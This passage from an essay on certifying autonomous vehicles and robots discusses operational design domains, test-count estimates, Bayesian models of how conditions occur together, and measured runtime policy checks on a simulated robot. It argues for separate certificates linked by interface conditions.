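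A failure rate also takes many more tests to estimate. Suppose the limit is 2 per cent and the developers expect a rate of 1 per cent. For a 5 per cent risk of wrongly rejecting a system at 1 per cent and a 5 per cent risk of wrongly accepting one at 2 per cent, Wiesbrock's formula gives:

n ≥ (1.645 × √(0.01 × 0.99) + 1.645 × √(0.02 × 0.98))² / 0.01² ≈ 1,550

Twenty-five tests can cover every pair of values, but it takes about 1,550 representative tests to tell these two failure rates apart. If the limit is one failure in 100 million and the expected rate is half that, the formula gives about three billion tests. Only a simulator could run that many, and the developers would need evidence that the simulator is realistic.

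### Writing the dependence into the ODD

Shakeri (2024), in *Formalization of Operational Domain and Operational Design Domain for Automated Vehicles*, treats the operational domain as every combination of values that the chosen attributes can take:

operational domain = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₙ

Each D is the set of possible values for one attribute. The ODD is the part of this domain that satisfies a specification built from simple statements using "and" and "not". In the example, a car may drive only on motorways, with no pedestrians and below 60 km/h. This ODD has product form because each statement limits one attribute and the statements are joined by "and".

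Shakeri leaves conditional statements to future work, but the existing grammar can already express some of them. "At most 40 km/h when it rains" means the same as:

not (rain and speed > 40)

The grammar can't directly express a speed limit that falls smoothly as visibility gets worse, because each statement compares an attribute with a fixed value. The writer would have to divide visibility into steps and give each its own limit. Shakeri also leaves measurement errors and time-dependent conditions to future work.

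Separate approvals also cause a problem when an assessor doesn't mention an attribute. Shakeri's basic assumption is that the specification then permits every value of that attribute, whereas Felske and colleagues exclude anything the ODD doesn't mention. A privacy assessor's approval probably won't mention braking distance, so under the exclusion rule, combining the approvals with "and" could leave nothing permitted. Shakeri's assumption lets the approvals work together, but it accidentally permits any condition that every assessor leaves to somebody else.

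### Models of how conditions occur together

Wiesbrock adds probabilities to a structured description of the ODD. The modeller first enters how often each condition occurs, then describes how the conditions depend on each other. An algorithm turns these inputs into a Bayesian network, a diagram that links each variable to the ones its probability depends on.

Suppose it snows 10 per cent of the time and is warm 60 per cent of the time. If snow and temperature were independent, 6 per cent of the test cases would have snow in warm weather and only 4 per cent snow in cold weather. The modeller can add a rule that it never snows when it is warm:

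| | Snow | No snow |
|---|---|---|
| Cold | 10% | 30% |
| Warm | 0% | 60% |

Snow still occurs 10 per cent of the time and warm weather 60 per cent, but the tests now contain two and a half times as much snow in cold weather. The modeller can also specify a looser relation by drawing a curve for temperature over the day. The algorithm then keeps the overall frequencies while placing most of the probability near the curve, and a noise setting controls how closely temperature follows it.

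The same model can handle some social requirements. Wiesbrock describes a system that is allowed to miss a person on a railway track at most once in 100 million cases. It misses light-skinned people once in 10 billion cases and dark-skinned people twice in 100 million. If both groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly at the limit, even though dark-skinned people are 200 times as likely to be missed. A fairness rule therefore creates another coupling between the normative and perceptual dimensions, because it requires separate perception tests for each group, with the other conditions in the proportions that group encounters.

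Wiesbrock demonstrates the method with a simplified railway that includes tracks, signals, weather and road crossings. The simulation can draw tracks and scenes from the model, but Wiesbrock hasn't yet used the model to test a particular AI system in detail. The road traffic is also unrealistic in one important way, because cars don't slow down near the crossing.

For institutional and social conditions, the main obstacle may be a lack of data. A weather service can say how often it snows, but a care home probably has no record of how often residents withdraw permission while the corridor is dark. If the home dims its lights during rest hours, a rough estimate would still be better than assuming that the two conditions are independent.

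In *Enhancing Uncertainty Quantification for Runtime Safety Assurance Using Causal Risk Analysis*, Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance (2025) start from a possible accident instead of a list of conditions. In their example, a self-parking car fails to detect a pedestrian. They use a fault tree, a diagram of the events that could cause this failure, to trace it back to conditions such as fog, darkness and speed. They then convert the tree into a Bayesian network and combine it with evidence about the training data, the model's uncertainty and the tests. As the car drives, the network updates a confidence score from the current conditions.

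This method can find couplings between dimensions that an expert might not think to write down. From simulated drives, the software learned that the limit on vehicle lighting depends on the angle of the sun. At 40 km/h and the same visibility, the rules allow up to about 107 lux when the sun-angle value is above 0.19, but only about 60 lux below that.

But the published rules aren't ready for use. With the higher sun angle, two rules conflict on whether a car at 60 km/h in dry weather is inside the ODD. If the fog figure means visibility in metres, as it does elsewhere in the paper, the rules also allow fast driving in very heavy rain when visibility is below about 2.6 kilometres but forbid it when visibility is better.

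The initial network can also lose a dependence that the method is meant to keep. When two causes must occur together, the network multiplies their probabilities. If it is dark 30 per cent of the time and rains 20 per cent of the time, the result for both together is 6 per cent. If it rains only after dark, the correct figure is 20 per cent. Experts or simulation data can correct this later. Bouchekir and Guzman Cancimance demonstrate the confidence score in the driving simulator CARLA, but report no error rates or comparison with a simpler method.

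### Measured checks on a simulated robot

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) measured how well software can enforce policies on a robot while it works, using a simulated arm on a mobile base. Before each action, their software checks whether the robot may use the requested skill and whether the details comply with the current policy. It can allow, change or deny the action, or ask a person. A watcher looks for violations during the action, and a recovery manager decides how to respond to a failure.

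They ran 1,000 trials for each design. Half contained an unauthorised request, and the rest contained a problem during the action, such as too much force or a person coming too close:

| Design | Unauthorised requests blocked | Violations detected during the action | Violations after which the robot continued unsafely | Successful recoveries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | 0% | 0% | 100% | 33.4% |
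| Checks inside each skill | 59.5% | 35.1% | 64.9% | 58.0% |
| Two-stage check before the action only | 96.2% | 0% | 100% | 38.3% |
| Checks before and during the action | 96.2% | 61.3% | 22.2% | 90.7% |

Continued checking is clearly valuable, because a check before the action can't detect a person who arrives later. The 61.3 per cent figure is much less informative, because Qin and colleagues chose how likely the watcher was to detect a violation. They gave it a sensitivity of 0.3, 0.5, 0.7 or 0.9, depending on the robot's setting, and used the four settings equally often. The average sensitivity was therefore 0.6, so the result mostly reflects the values they chose.

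Qin and colleagues recognise this concern, and they repeated the trials with sensitivities from 0 to 1. Detection rose from 0 to 96.4 per cent, and unsafe continuation fell from 79.6 per cent to 0. They say that higher sensitivity causes more false alarms, but they report no false-alarm rate for these trials, so an operator couldn't use the results to choose a setting.

The clearest coupling is between context and the check for people near the robot. The watcher runs this check only in the setting for spaces shared with humans, where its sensitivity is 0.9. The experiment used that setting a quarter of the time, so the watcher should detect about 0.9 × ¼ = 22.5 per cent of people who came too close; the measured figure was 24.8 per cent. An assessor who tested the check only in the human-shared setting would expect it to detect about nine people in ten. But if a visitor walks into a laboratory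 while the robot is in its testing setting, the check is off, so a mistake about context removes a physical safeguard.

The experiment also provides some support for separate checks. In another set of trials, the complete system blocked 97.2 per cent of unauthorised requests. It blocked 50.9 per cent without the check on skills and 56.7 per cent without the check on policy details. Only about 10 per cent of the requests were therefore blocked by both reduced systems (50.9 + 56.7 − 97.2 = 10.4), so each check blocks many requests that the other misses.

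The violations, the detection and the human approvals were all simulated without a real robot, and the approvals were random. The results can help engineers compare designs, but they don't show how often a real sensor would detect a person or how carefully a supervisor would read a request.

### The best case for separate certification

Despite these couplings, there is a good practical argument for certifying dimensions separately. Different people control them, the evidence for them differs, and they change at different rates:

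| Dimension | Who might control it | Evidence | When it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical | manufacturer | braking and stability tests | with new hardware |
| Perceptual | software supplier | detection tests in different light | with each update |
| Contextual | site operator | timetables and occupancy records | daily or weekly |
| Governance | authority or institution | laws, permits and orders | sometimes within minutes |
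| Normative | residents, or a body acting for them | consent and written policies | when people change their minds |

If a care home changes its timetable every week and a supplier updates the robot's vision software every month, a single certificate for everything would need renewing 64 times a year, mostly for changes that don't affect the brakes. It would also need more than one assessor, because a privacy officer isn't qualified to judge brakes and a brake engineer has no authority to consent for a resident.

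Separate certificates can still account for a coupling if they include interface conditions, which state what one assessor needs from another. In the dim corridor, the link between perception and braking is the distance at which the robot detects a person. The perception assessor certifies this distance, d, for each level of light. The braking assessor certifies a reaction time of half a second and a deceleration of 0.5 metres per second squared. The robot may drive at speed v, in metres per second, only if it can stop within d metres:

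0.5v + v² ≤ d

With a detection distance of 1 metre, the highest safe speed is about 0.78 metres per second. If a better camera increases the distance to 2 metres, the limit rises to about 1.19. Nobody has to repeat the brake tests, and the perception assessor doesn't need to know how the brakes work. A real limit would also need a safety margin.

Interface conditions can also reduce testing. If light and speed are the only coupled dimensions, 25 tests cover all their combinations and 12 more cover the remaining values on the other three, making 37 tests instead of 3,125. This saving depends on the other three being separate, which the assessors also need evidence for. The 125-test design could help them look for unknown couplings. If the robot repeatedly fails a test in which every value is within its own range, an interface condition is probably missing.

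The other couplings need different conditions. To handle lost evidence, each certificate should list the sensors and settings it relies on. The care-home robot could then have one perception certificate for camera and lidar and another for lidar alone. If a resident bans cameras, the robot would switch to the limits in the lidar certificate, or stay out if it has no such certificate. The switch has to be automatic, because consent can change in a moment and new perception tests may take weeks. For overrides and fallbacks, the rule for a zone should specify whose order takes priority and, as VDA's release zones already do, how the robot responds when it loses permission.

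Somebody still has to be responsible for the whole set of interface conditions. Five dimensions form ten pairs and ten groups of three, any of which could contain a coupling. Germany's state authorities do part of this work when they assess whether a particular car suits an area. In a care home, the operator could do it with help from the manufacturer. Whoever is responsible needs the power to refuse a combination even when every separate certificate is in order.
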